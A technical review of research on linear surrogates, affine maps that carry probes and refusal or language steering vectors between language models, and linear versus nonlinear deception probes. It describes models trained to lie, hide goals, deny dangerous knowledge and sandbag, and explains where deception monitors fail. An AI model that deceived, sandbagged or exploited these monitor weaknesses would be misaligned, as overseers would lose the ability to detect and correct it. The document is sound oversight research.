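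Successful steering may tell us more about linear surrogates than failed steering does. The intended answer is "A" on some questions and "B" on others. If affine surrogates replaced all the later blocks, a steering vector would change the difference between the "A" and "B" logits by the same amount on every question, apart from the effect of the final normalization. If each letter were the intended answer half the time, about half the questions would move the wrong way. In a set where only 3% do, the later layers must be combining the vector with the content of the question, which a fixed affine map can't do.

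Refusal is an easier case because refusals start with much the same words whatever the request, so a constant push toward "I can't" is enough to produce one. Harmful and harmless requests are also well separated in the activations, which, according to Braun's findings, should make refusal relatively easy to steer.

### How much of the response would survive

The steering response would probably survive best when surrogates replace only one or two layers, since the residual stream carries the vector past them to the intact layers. If surrogates replaced all the later blocks, the 90% estimate would probably be too high, possibly by a lot, because the fixed-attention experiment kept the MLPs nonlinear.

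A surrogate is most likely to work when plain harmless requests are steered toward refusal at a strength of about 1. Steering away from refusal would probably survive less well, because it lost about twice as much when the attention patterns were fixed. A surrogate is least likely to work at strengths far outside its calibration data, or when the right response depends on combining the vector with details of the prompt. A direct test would measure the change in refusal rate at several strengths, with and without the surrogate, on plain and disguised requests.

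Even a perfect result would not show that the model still refuses on its own, because adding r supplies the signal that the model would otherwise have to compute from the request. In the earlier toy example, the surrogate fitted on ordinary text refused only 1% of the requests that the original layer refused. Adding 5 to the output of either would lead to refusal of 99% of all requests.

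## Carrying probes and steering vectors between models with an affine map

Researchers also fit affine maps between two models, a technique called stitching. An affine stitch takes a vector from one model's residual stream and predicts the vector the other model would have for the same text. It doesn't replace any layer, but like a linear surrogate, it is usually fitted by minimizing squared error on ordinary text. Stitching experiments therefore show whether a map fitted that way preserves the directions that probes and steering vectors use.

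The map is necessary because two models can represent the same concept in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that a steering vector copied unchanged between independently trained models can push behavior the wrong way.

### How stitching works

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of models from the same family. Call the smaller model A and the larger one B. They picked a layer of A, found the layer of B whose activations correlated with it best, and ran both models on the same web text. They then trained two maps on the recorded activations:

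h_B ≈ U h_A + u,  h_A ≈ D h_B + d.

U maps activations from the smaller model to the larger one, and D maps them from the larger to the smaller. The training loss had four terms, none of which measured text prediction. Two measured each map's error in predicting the other model's activations. The other two measured the error after mapping each model's activations to the other model and back, which encouraged the maps to invert each other.

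To test a stitch, they ran text through the first part of one model, applied the map, and ran the result through the later layers of the other model. The table gives the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity). The percentages are relative to the intact model that supplied the later layers.

| A and B | A intact | B intact | A into B | B into A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
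| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so these percentages make the damage look small. Mapping from Gemma 2B into 9B multiplies perplexity by about 2.5, and mapping from 9B into 2B multiplies it by about 1.23.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. This fits the GPT-2 result, where the stitch from Small into Medium has almost the same loss as Small alone. It explains little of the Gemma result, because the stitch from 2B into 9B has a much higher loss than the 2B model alone (3.28 against 2.52). Either the map loses much of what the 2B model had computed, or the 9B model's later layers can't use it in the form the map produces.

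Mapping activations from the smaller model A to the larger model B and back raised the loss by less than 1% in every pair. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, because B's residual stream has more dimensions, so almost any affine map into it can be undone even if the models have nothing in common. Mapping from Gemma 9B to 2B and back, which compresses 3,584 dimensions into 2,304, raised the loss by 13%.

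### A good stitch doesn't make the layers linear

A successful stitch shows that two residual streams have a roughly linear relationship at one point. The layers before and after that point can still be strongly nonlinear. Suppose model A's activation there is h_A = f(x) and model B's is h_B = Rf(x), the same vector in rotated coordinates. Then h_B = R h_A exactly, however nonlinear f is.

The loss table doesn't show how well a linear surrogate would work inside either model, and adding a second stitch at a later layer wouldn't change this. If both stitches were exact, the layers between them would compute the same function in both models, up to a change of coordinates, but that function could still be nonlinear.

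### Probes and vectors travel by different maps

A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the constant in the map cancels and the vector for B is Uv. The constant also canceled for a chain of affine surrogates.

A probe turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To use it on model B, one first has to convert B's activation into A's coordinates:

w·(D h_B + d) = (Dᵀw)·h_B + w·d.

The probe for B is therefore Dᵀw, which uses the map in the opposite direction. The constant w·d shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change AUROC, but it matters if an auditor wants to keep the original alarm threshold.

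Using the wrong map can ruin a probe. Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma-3-12B from two other models. With the correct map, the probes kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the steering map, they kept at most 17%, and one did slightly worse than chance.

### Steering a model into another language

Chen and colleagues first transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller model's full residual stream were about as accurate on the larger model as probes trained on the larger model itself. Probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features also transferred well in most tasks, but worked poorly on programming code and language until they were retrained.

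The main steering test used the two Gemma models and 20 European languages. For each language, the steering vector was the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text. The table shows how often a model answered in the target language on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language.

| Target language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
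|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Across all 20 languages, the 9B model answered in the target language 32% of the time with its own vectors and 22% of the time with vectors carried over from the 2B model. Few individual languages were close to these averages. The carried vectors worked on more than half the prompts in six languages and on at most 4% in twelve.

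In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the carried vector did far better than the 9B model's own, which worked less than 10% of the time. A transfer can therefore look good next to the receiving model's own vector simply because that vector is poor. The map failed more clearly in Greek, where each model's own vector worked on more than 80% of prompts but the vector carried from 2B to 9B almost never worked.

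Vectors for languages that are more common in web text carried over better. The calibration data could explain this, since a map fitted on text with very little Greek may map Greek inaccurately. If so, the same problem could affect refusal, because harmful requests to a chatbot are also rare in web text.

A separate analysis of the GPT-2 stitch suggests that the uneven pattern extends beyond languages. Features that track sentence structure carried over fairly consistently, while features that track meaning tended to carry over either well or badly. A good average would therefore be weak evidence that any one feature carried over well.

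### From small models to large ones

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that an affine map connects the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted a map from Gemma-2 2B to 9B on ten million tokens and tested 13 behaviors with multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how much the 9B model preferred one answer with its own steering vector and with the one mapped from the 2B model.

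The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73, for preferring short-term rewards, to 0.98, for the belief that humans are not watching the model. The average was 0.96 for willingness to use physical force for benevolent goals and 0.81 for a task on accepting correction.

These correlations overstate the evidence for successful steering because they compare preferences across questions, and the 9B model prefers some answers even without steering. With no steering, the correlation would be 1, and a carried vector that did nothing could still score highly at low strengths. A better test would subtract the unsteered preference first. The formula Bello and colleagues give for the carried vector also includes the map's constant, which should cancel when mapping a difference. Including it pushes every carried vector in the same direction.

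*VERS* (2026) tests a much wider range of model sizes. A steering direction mapped from Qwen3-1.7B shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models and reduced expressions of doubt at every tested size, up to 235 billion parameters. The steering strength was tuned separately for each model. *VERS* also uses affine maps to apply a tool trained on the 1.7B model to two larger models. The tool describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. It recovered 33 to 39% of the variance in the larger models' activations, compared with 63% in the 1.7B model's.

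### Probes and steering across three families

Sadeghi and Becker compared probes and steering vectors on the same pairs of models, drawn from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted each map on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, without labels for the concepts they later tested. The table compares the carried probe and the carried steering vector (a difference in averages) with the receiving model's own. For probes, it shows the share of AUROC above 0.5 that was retained. For steering, it shows the share of the effect on answers that was retained when both vectors had the same side effect on unrelated text.

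| From → to | Truthfulness: map's R² | Probe | Steering | Sentiment: map's R² | Probe | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.16 | 81% | 64% | 0.33 | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.26 | 89% | 44% | 0.47 | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.14 | 83% | 54% | 0.24 | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.25 | 88% | 53% | 0.37 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.15 | 91% | 62% | 0.23 | 91% | 70% |
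| Gemma → Qwen | 0.13 | 89% | 69% | 0.28 | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept more than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from measuring probes by AUROC, which changes little near its maximum even when the two classes move noticeably closer together. Measured by the distance between the classes, the carried probes kept 65 to 79%, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The pattern was clearer for a third concept, whether a model can answer a question, where probes kept 89 to 96% and steering vectors kept 30 to 79%.

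R² was again a poor guide to how well a map would work. The maps' R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the text used to test the concepts. Yet for truthfulness, the map with the lowest R² carried the most effective steering vector, and the map with the highest R² the least effective.

Cosine similarity could also be a poor predictor of a vector's effect. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but produced about 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's own vector apparently lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

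The three models appear to be more alike in where a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The maps also fit these texts badly, which may explain some of the lost steering.

### A deception probe that crosses families

*Rift* (Nyoma, June 2026) reported that a deception probe trained on one model family worked on two others without retraining. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, and the lies were answers they gave to 24 factual questions when instructed to play a role.

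Nyoma transferred probes between model families without an affine map. Nyoma gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and described each new activation by its cosine similarity to the activations on those prompts. Each activation becomes a list of 48 numbers that stays the same when the model's coordinates are rotated. A linear probe trained on these lists in one model family had an average AUROC of 0.933 in the others.

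The instructions to lie made the prompts longer, so the probe could have been detecting length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90. It dropped sharply for transfer involving Phi-3, falling from 0.96 to nearly zero from Qwen to Phi-3. A score near zero means the probe still separated lies from honest answers but ranked them in reverse. The padding changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so the drop could be due to either length or the padding itself.

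In another test, Nyoma trained the probe on role-play lies and applied it to a different model family's lies in a bluffing game. The average AUROC was 0.821, which makes it less likely that the probe merely recognized the wording of one prompt. But the models were still following instructions to deceive, so the probe may partly detect those instructions. The transfer claim is reasonably well supported for two small models and unresolved for the third.

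### The chat-template gap

Chen and colleagues got their weakest steering results on instruction following, such as keeping to a required answer format. They stitched the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and carried vectors for individual instructions between them. Some carried vectors worked better than no steering, and a few matched the receiving model's own vectors, but none outperformed them. Vectors carried from the small model to the large one were generally weak.

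The researchers suspect the cause is the chat template, the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They computed the instruction vectors at the last token of prompts in this format, but trained the map on text without template tokens. They didn't refit the map on chats to test this explanation. Small samples are another possible cause, since some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples.

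The same gap could affect refusal vectors, though this is an inference. Researchers often compute these vectors just before the reply begins, at tokens that belong to the chat template. Weng and colleagues found that late MLPs write much of the refusal signal at that position. A map fitted on web text would have to carry the vector without any data from that position.

The problem may be smaller than it first appears, because a refusal vector v is a difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the correct map at template tokens is U′h + u′, but the map fitted on web text is Uh + u. The constants cancel when either map is applied to a difference, so the error in the carried vector is (U − U′)v. Anything the template adds equally to both kinds of request also cancels. The carried vector is therefore wrong only if U and U′ map v differently.

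That could easily happen if this difference hardly varies in web text, because ridge regression and gradient training both tend to underestimate the map along such directions. If the correct vector in the receiving model has two perpendicular parts of equal length, and the map keeps all of the first but only a tenth of the second, the carried vector's cosine similarity with the correct one is 0.77. Rescaling the carried vector to its original length wouldn't help, because that doesn't change its direction.

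### Stitching studies that measured refusal

The little direct evidence on refusal is more encouraging. Bello and colleagues carried refusal vectors in both directions between Gemma-2 2B and 9B and report that they had the same effect as each model's own vector. They draw the same conclusion from a map fitted on a mixture that was one-third chat data and from one fitted only on pretraining text, which suggests that transfer can work without chat data. But they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength, and the judge rated harmlessness, which isn't quite the same as refusal.

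Bosco and Srinivasan also carried refusal directions between transformers and models without attention. Removing the carried direction generally weakened refusal about as much as removing the receiving model's own direction, while removing a random direction had much less effect. However, they fitted their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, and they point out that a flexible map fitted this way could construct the receiving model's refusal direction instead of finding a match for it.

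They therefore repeated the test with a pure rotation, which can't stretch or shrink any direction, and refusal still weakened. A harm probe carried by rotation also generalized about as well as the receiving model's own. On the hardest category of harm, which the researchers left out of the fit, the carried probe scored 0.75 and the receiving model's own scored 0.78. These results are good evidence that the models represent harm in similar ways, but they don't show that a map fitted on ordinary text would align those representations. Even a rotation can mainly align harm if that is the main difference among its calibration prompts.

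Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted maps between activations at the last token of instruction prompts for 42 ordered pairs of chat models. Their method, MATCHA, uses several layers of one model to predict each layer of the other and includes a small nonlinear network. It transferred refusal steering between models more effectively than a separate linear map for each layer. Probes that detect hallucinated answers had an average AUROC of about 0.60 with the linear maps and 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA.

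The separate linear maps could easily have overfitted, so this result doesn't show that the models have a nonlinear relationship. The calibration set had at most 1,030 conversations, and the researchers used one token from each, which gave them fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. MATCHA shares one feature map across all layers, so it has many more examples to learn from. Sudakov and colleagues also tested a version with the same nonlinear network but only one source layer for each target layer. It scored 0.65 to 0.66, so combining layers accounts for only part of the improvement.

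*PRISM* (2026) describes a stricter way to fit the map, using only harmless inputs. Answering the template question requires one more comparison, between two maps for the same pair of chat models, fitted on equal amounts of harmless text, with template tokens in only one of the two sets. If the refusal vector carried over well only with the map fitted on template tokens, the missing tokens would explain the failure. If it failed with both maps, the likelier causes would be the lack of harmful requests in the calibration data or a real difference between the models.

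## Detecting deception with linear and nonlinear probes

Most deception detectors that read a model's activations are linear probes, so they can work only if deception is linearly readable. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that it is. For one version of the probe, the researchers placed true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. On Llama-3.3-70B, their probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading.

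Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, point out that the 2025 paper emphasized that its probes were not yet robust enough to serve as a defense on their own. The 2025 paper also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flags 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. This kind of error wouldn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

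Later tests found many settings where such probes fail, sometimes so badly that they rank lies as more honest than the truth. One possible explanation is that models encode deception nonlinearly, in which case no linear probe could read it reliably. But if a linear probe trained on different examples succeeds on the same activations, nonlinear encoding can't explain the failure.

### Narrow training data

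In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. The original probes apparently failed because their training data led them to learn features of one writing style along with deception, not because they were linear.

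Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because one direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more recovered the signal. This sounds like evidence against linear encoding, but it needn't be. If a logistic regression combines five directions u₁ to u₅ with weights c₁ to c₅, its score is

c₁(u₁·h) + … + c₅(u₅·h) = (c₁u₁ + … + c₅u₅)·h,

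which is again a projection of the activation h onto one direction. The result may therefore mean that the first direction tried was a poor one, not that no good direction exists.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) show how a probe can learn a poor direction when a better one is available, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception and tested it on other kinds of deception. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components of the role-play data. Linear probes trained directly on the test datasets scored 0.87 to 0.95 within those components, so the components contained the relevant information in linear form.

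Next, they restricted the probe to some of the 100 components, still fitting its weights on role play alone. With the best 15 or so, its score rose to 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. They chose these components using labeled examples of the target deception, so an auditor could not expect to match these scores. When a language model chose 19 components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any target data, the probe scored 0.881 and 0.662. That recovers most of the loss on insider trading but little of it on sandbagging.

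As a related remedy, Mahadik and Skapars asked Llama 3.2-3B to play honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and found the main directions along which its activations differed. Probes restricted to three of these directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

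### When two labels coincide

A probe can also fail because its training labels fit more than one concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Trial | True bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
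| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials gets identical labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the expected answer, so the researcher can't tell from the training data which one it detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

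Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a linear probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit. A probe fitted only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same activations, which might lead an auditor to conclude mistakenly that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The second probe had about twice as much training data, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. It also needed labeled examples of the model lying, which an auditor may not have. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Still, the result shows that a probe can score near zero even when the activations contain the truth.

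Checking the probe on additional honest examples wouldn't reveal the problem. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A linear probe can also find the expected answer easily. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that the model's "true" or "false" output is linearly decodable under both honest and deceptive instructions.

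### Compliance mistaken for honesty

The same ambiguity affects probes proposed as practical lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores a true answer that breaks the formatting instruction, "(13)", and a false answer that follows it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which means they mostly rated the correctly formatted false answer as the honest one. The exception scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on one involving a character's false beliefs.

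In the main test, the model played characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. The instruction-based probe from the 2025 paper scored 0.862 when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character. This comparison is too easy, because the system prompt alone is enough to identify the false answers. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, the score fell to 0.438.

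They then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, adding yes/no questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the model cannot both obey and tell the truth. The new probe scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the formatting test. The most similar probe without the added questions scored 0.885 and 0.105. The new probe's training data also included an extra topic, but the added questions are the most likely reason for such a large change on the formatting test.

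These results partly reflect the definition of lying. The study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the character would believe it. The new probe may have other weaknesses, since its designers chose the training data to remove confusions they already knew about. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known confusions but only 0.171 on the characters, so at least one other confusion must exist.

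### Misleading answers that aren't false

A true statement can also be dishonest if it misleads. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer to each of 97 questions. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the honest answer is that they are herbivores, the lie is that they are carnivores, and the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

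Berger trained linear truth probes either on isolated true and false statements or on the same statements as replies to questions. The table shows how often each probe flagged an answer as deceptive.

| Model and training text | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
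| Gemma-2-9B, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Probes trained on isolated statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Training on dialogue helped in all three models, although the Mistral probes were only 61 to 66% accurate on ordinary true and false statements, so their results are weaker evidence. The probes trained on dialogue might be reacting to the fact that the hippopotamus answer doesn't address the question, rather than detecting deception.

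### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations

Giving both kinds of probe the same activations is a more direct way to look for nonlinear encoding. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared logistic regression with a quadratic probe, which can also use products of activations, on four kinds of lie that differed from the training data. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the average AUROC was 0.47 for the linear probe and 0.42 for the quadratic one. In Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe did slightly better, about 0.55 against 0.50, mostly because of one dataset where it scored 0.54, still close to guessing, and the linear probe scored 0.35.

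The comparison somewhat disadvantages the quadratic probe, because Moustafa and colleagues trained the probes on individual tokens but tested them on the average activation over a whole response. This mismatch makes little difference for a linear probe, whose score on the average activation equals the average of its token scores. For a quadratic probe, these two values can differ a lot.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something the model had reason to know. Four types of probe were trained on it. The linear probe and the MLP probe (a small two-layer network) read one token, with a separate probe for each of six layers. The covariance probe and the axial probe (a small transformer) read all six layers together over the final user message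 and reply.

The table shows the AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts for Qwen3.5-397B, and the median AUROC on eight smaller models that Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned about hidden goals.

| Probe | Parameters (Qwen3.5-397B) | Held-out FIBS | Hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25 thousand | 0.925 | 0.90 |
| MLP | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.89 |
| Covariance | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.90 |
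| Axial | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.91 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the larger probes also use more tokens and combine layers. The extra input probably matters more than the probe's flexibility, since the covariance probe beats the MLP probe with half as many parameters. A linear probe that used the same tokens and layers would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

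On held-out FIBS transcripts, the MLP probe did better than the linear one in Qwen3.5-397B and in Nemotron-3 Ultra (0.982 against 0.969). It did slightly worse in Kimi K3 with the same training settings (0.917 against 0.923), but better with settings tuned for that model (0.946). These results are the best evidence here that a linear probe misses something, but there are two other possible explanations.

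The linear probe may not have finished training. Its loss was still falling at the highest learning rate tried, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a wider search to improve it. Underfitting can make a large difference, as it did with Whipp's surrogate for GPT-2.

The dataset may also favor the MLP. About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. That reply is false if it is "no" after an honest answer or "yes" after a dishonest one. As with the "exactly one is true" concept earlier, no weighted sum of the two facts, whether the answer was honest and whether the reply was "yes", can detect a false reply. A linear probe needs the model to have combined these facts already, while an MLP probe can do some of the combining itself. The MLP's advantage may therefore come from this extra step rather than from reading a nonlinear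 representation of deception.

The advantage disappeared on hidden goals, where the test data differed from the training data. In the agent-monitoring tests, the four probe types scored within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP 0.94 and the other two 0.98.

### Models trained to hide a goal

Hidden goals are a hard test for lie detectors because the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in a particular way, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models.

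Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same models and one of their own. Even their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.90, which suggests that the earlier probes had too little varied training data. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't penalize a badly placed threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a new probe on each altered model's activations and kept only lies that the model's written reasoning confirmed.

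In the most striking example, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them has it. Their transcripts have the same structure once the reasoning is removed. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

The denials come from different models, so their activations could differ for reasons other than lying. A test within one model is more convincing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and flagged 2% of the denials to free users, even though the system prompts differed only in customer type.

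The results across all eight models are weaker than the best case. At a threshold that flags 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers, gave a median AUROC of 0.91, about the same as the probe's.

Sometimes there may be no lie to detect because the model believes what it says, and a more flexible detector won't help in those cases. The probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, but 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior. Without the example, the model may not have represented itself as underperforming. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports a similar problem with two hostile versions of Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent always flagged one version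 and never flagged the other.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Failure | Likeliest cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New writing styles (Kumar) | Narrow data | Strong: varied training text fixes it |
| Role play to insider trading (Yoo and Skapars) | Narrow data | Strong: another direction works on the same activations |
| Role play to sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | Narrow data | Moderate: the full repair needs labeled sandbagging |
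| Lying to rivals (Jayabahu) | Ambiguous labels | Strong, but only for a simple game |
| Obedient false answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | Ambiguous labels | Strong |
| Misleading answers (Berger) | Ambiguous labels: "false" stands in for "deceptive" | Moderate |
| Denials of dangerous knowledge (Moustafa and colleagues) | Probably ambiguous labels | Weak |
| Linear probe behind MLP on FIBS (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Possibly nonlinearity | Weak: training and dataset design could explain it |

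The hardest results to explain come from Moustafa and colleagues' tests of models that claimed not to know how to do something hazardous when they did. In Mistral, the linear probe scored 0.13 to 0.14, so it consistently rated these lies as honest. Safety training encourages models not to share such knowledge, so a probe that tracks compliance would rate the denial as honest. That would fit von Klinski and colleagues' results, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation on this dataset. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since Cooney and colleagues report labeling errors in a related set of harmful prompts.

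Nonlinearity has the least evidence of the three causes, but it could still be one. Researchers have mostly tried to fix failures with better data, and when that worked, they had little reason to try anything else.

### What happens if the layers before the probe change

A search found no study that tested a deception probe after replacing the layers before it with linear surrogates. The nearest case is *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), which removed half of the weights in several models and trained new truth probes on the pruned models. These probes were less robust than probes trained on the original models. However, pruning leaves the activation functions in place, so the result provides little evidence about what the nonlinear part of a layer contributes.

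Linear probes can detect deception in the original model, but they might not work once linear surrogates replace its layers. As with an affine stitch, a linear probe on a surrogate's output is equivalent to a linear probe on its input. So if surrogates replace several whole blocks in a row, a linear probe after the last one can't do better than the best linear probe before the first.

In one of Jayabahu's experiments, the prompt doesn't state the secret bit but gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is shorter than Q". The bit depends on which queue is longer and which way the rule runs, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives it. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe did no better than chance through layer 16 but later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. If linear surrogates replaced every block after layer 16, the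 probe for the inferred bit would stay at about chance, however well the surrogates predicted ordinary text.

The FIBS probes could have the same weakness. The hidden-goal tests compare a probe's score when the model's final reply is "Yes." with its score when the reply is "No." Suppose the activation were a sum t + a, where t depends only on the earlier conversation and a only on the reply. The difference between a linear probe's two scores would then be w·(a_yes − a_no), which is the same for every conversation and so couldn't reveal a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare probabilities instead of raw scores, so this argument is only approximate. But the linear probe's success suggests that earlier layers combine the conversation and the reply nonadditively.

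Replacing a single block would probably do less damage, because the residual stream carries earlier results past it and other blocks may compute the same things. To test this, researchers could train one probe on the original model and another on the altered model, then compare how well they work on the altered model. If only the old probe failed, the information would still be there in different coordinates, but if both failed, the surrogate would have removed it, at least in any form a linear probe can detect. Researchers should train both probes on examples where truth and compliance conflict, since otherwise a probe could score perfectly by detecting the expected answer.

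## Replacement models that are linear for one prompt

A linear surrogate applies one map to every input, so it misses how a layer's computation changes between inputs. Another approach computes a separate linear map for each prompt. This map can reproduce the model's output on that prompt exactly, including a refusal, but it may reveal little about how the model will respond to other prompts.

### Freezing everything nonlinear

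Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the fact that every operation in many open models has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. The input-dependent part is the scaling factor in normalization, the attention pattern in attention, and a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the input in the Swish activation function.

Golden runs the model on a prompt and holds every A(x) at the value it took during that run. What remains is linear:

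y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ.

Here xᵢ is the starting vector of token i, Jᵢ is a matrix, and y is the final vector from which the model scores the next token. In double-precision arithmetic, the sum reproduces y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version of the work, Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, so the error is just rounding. This method also freezes the MLPs and normalization, which the steering experiment with fixed attention patterns left nonlinear.

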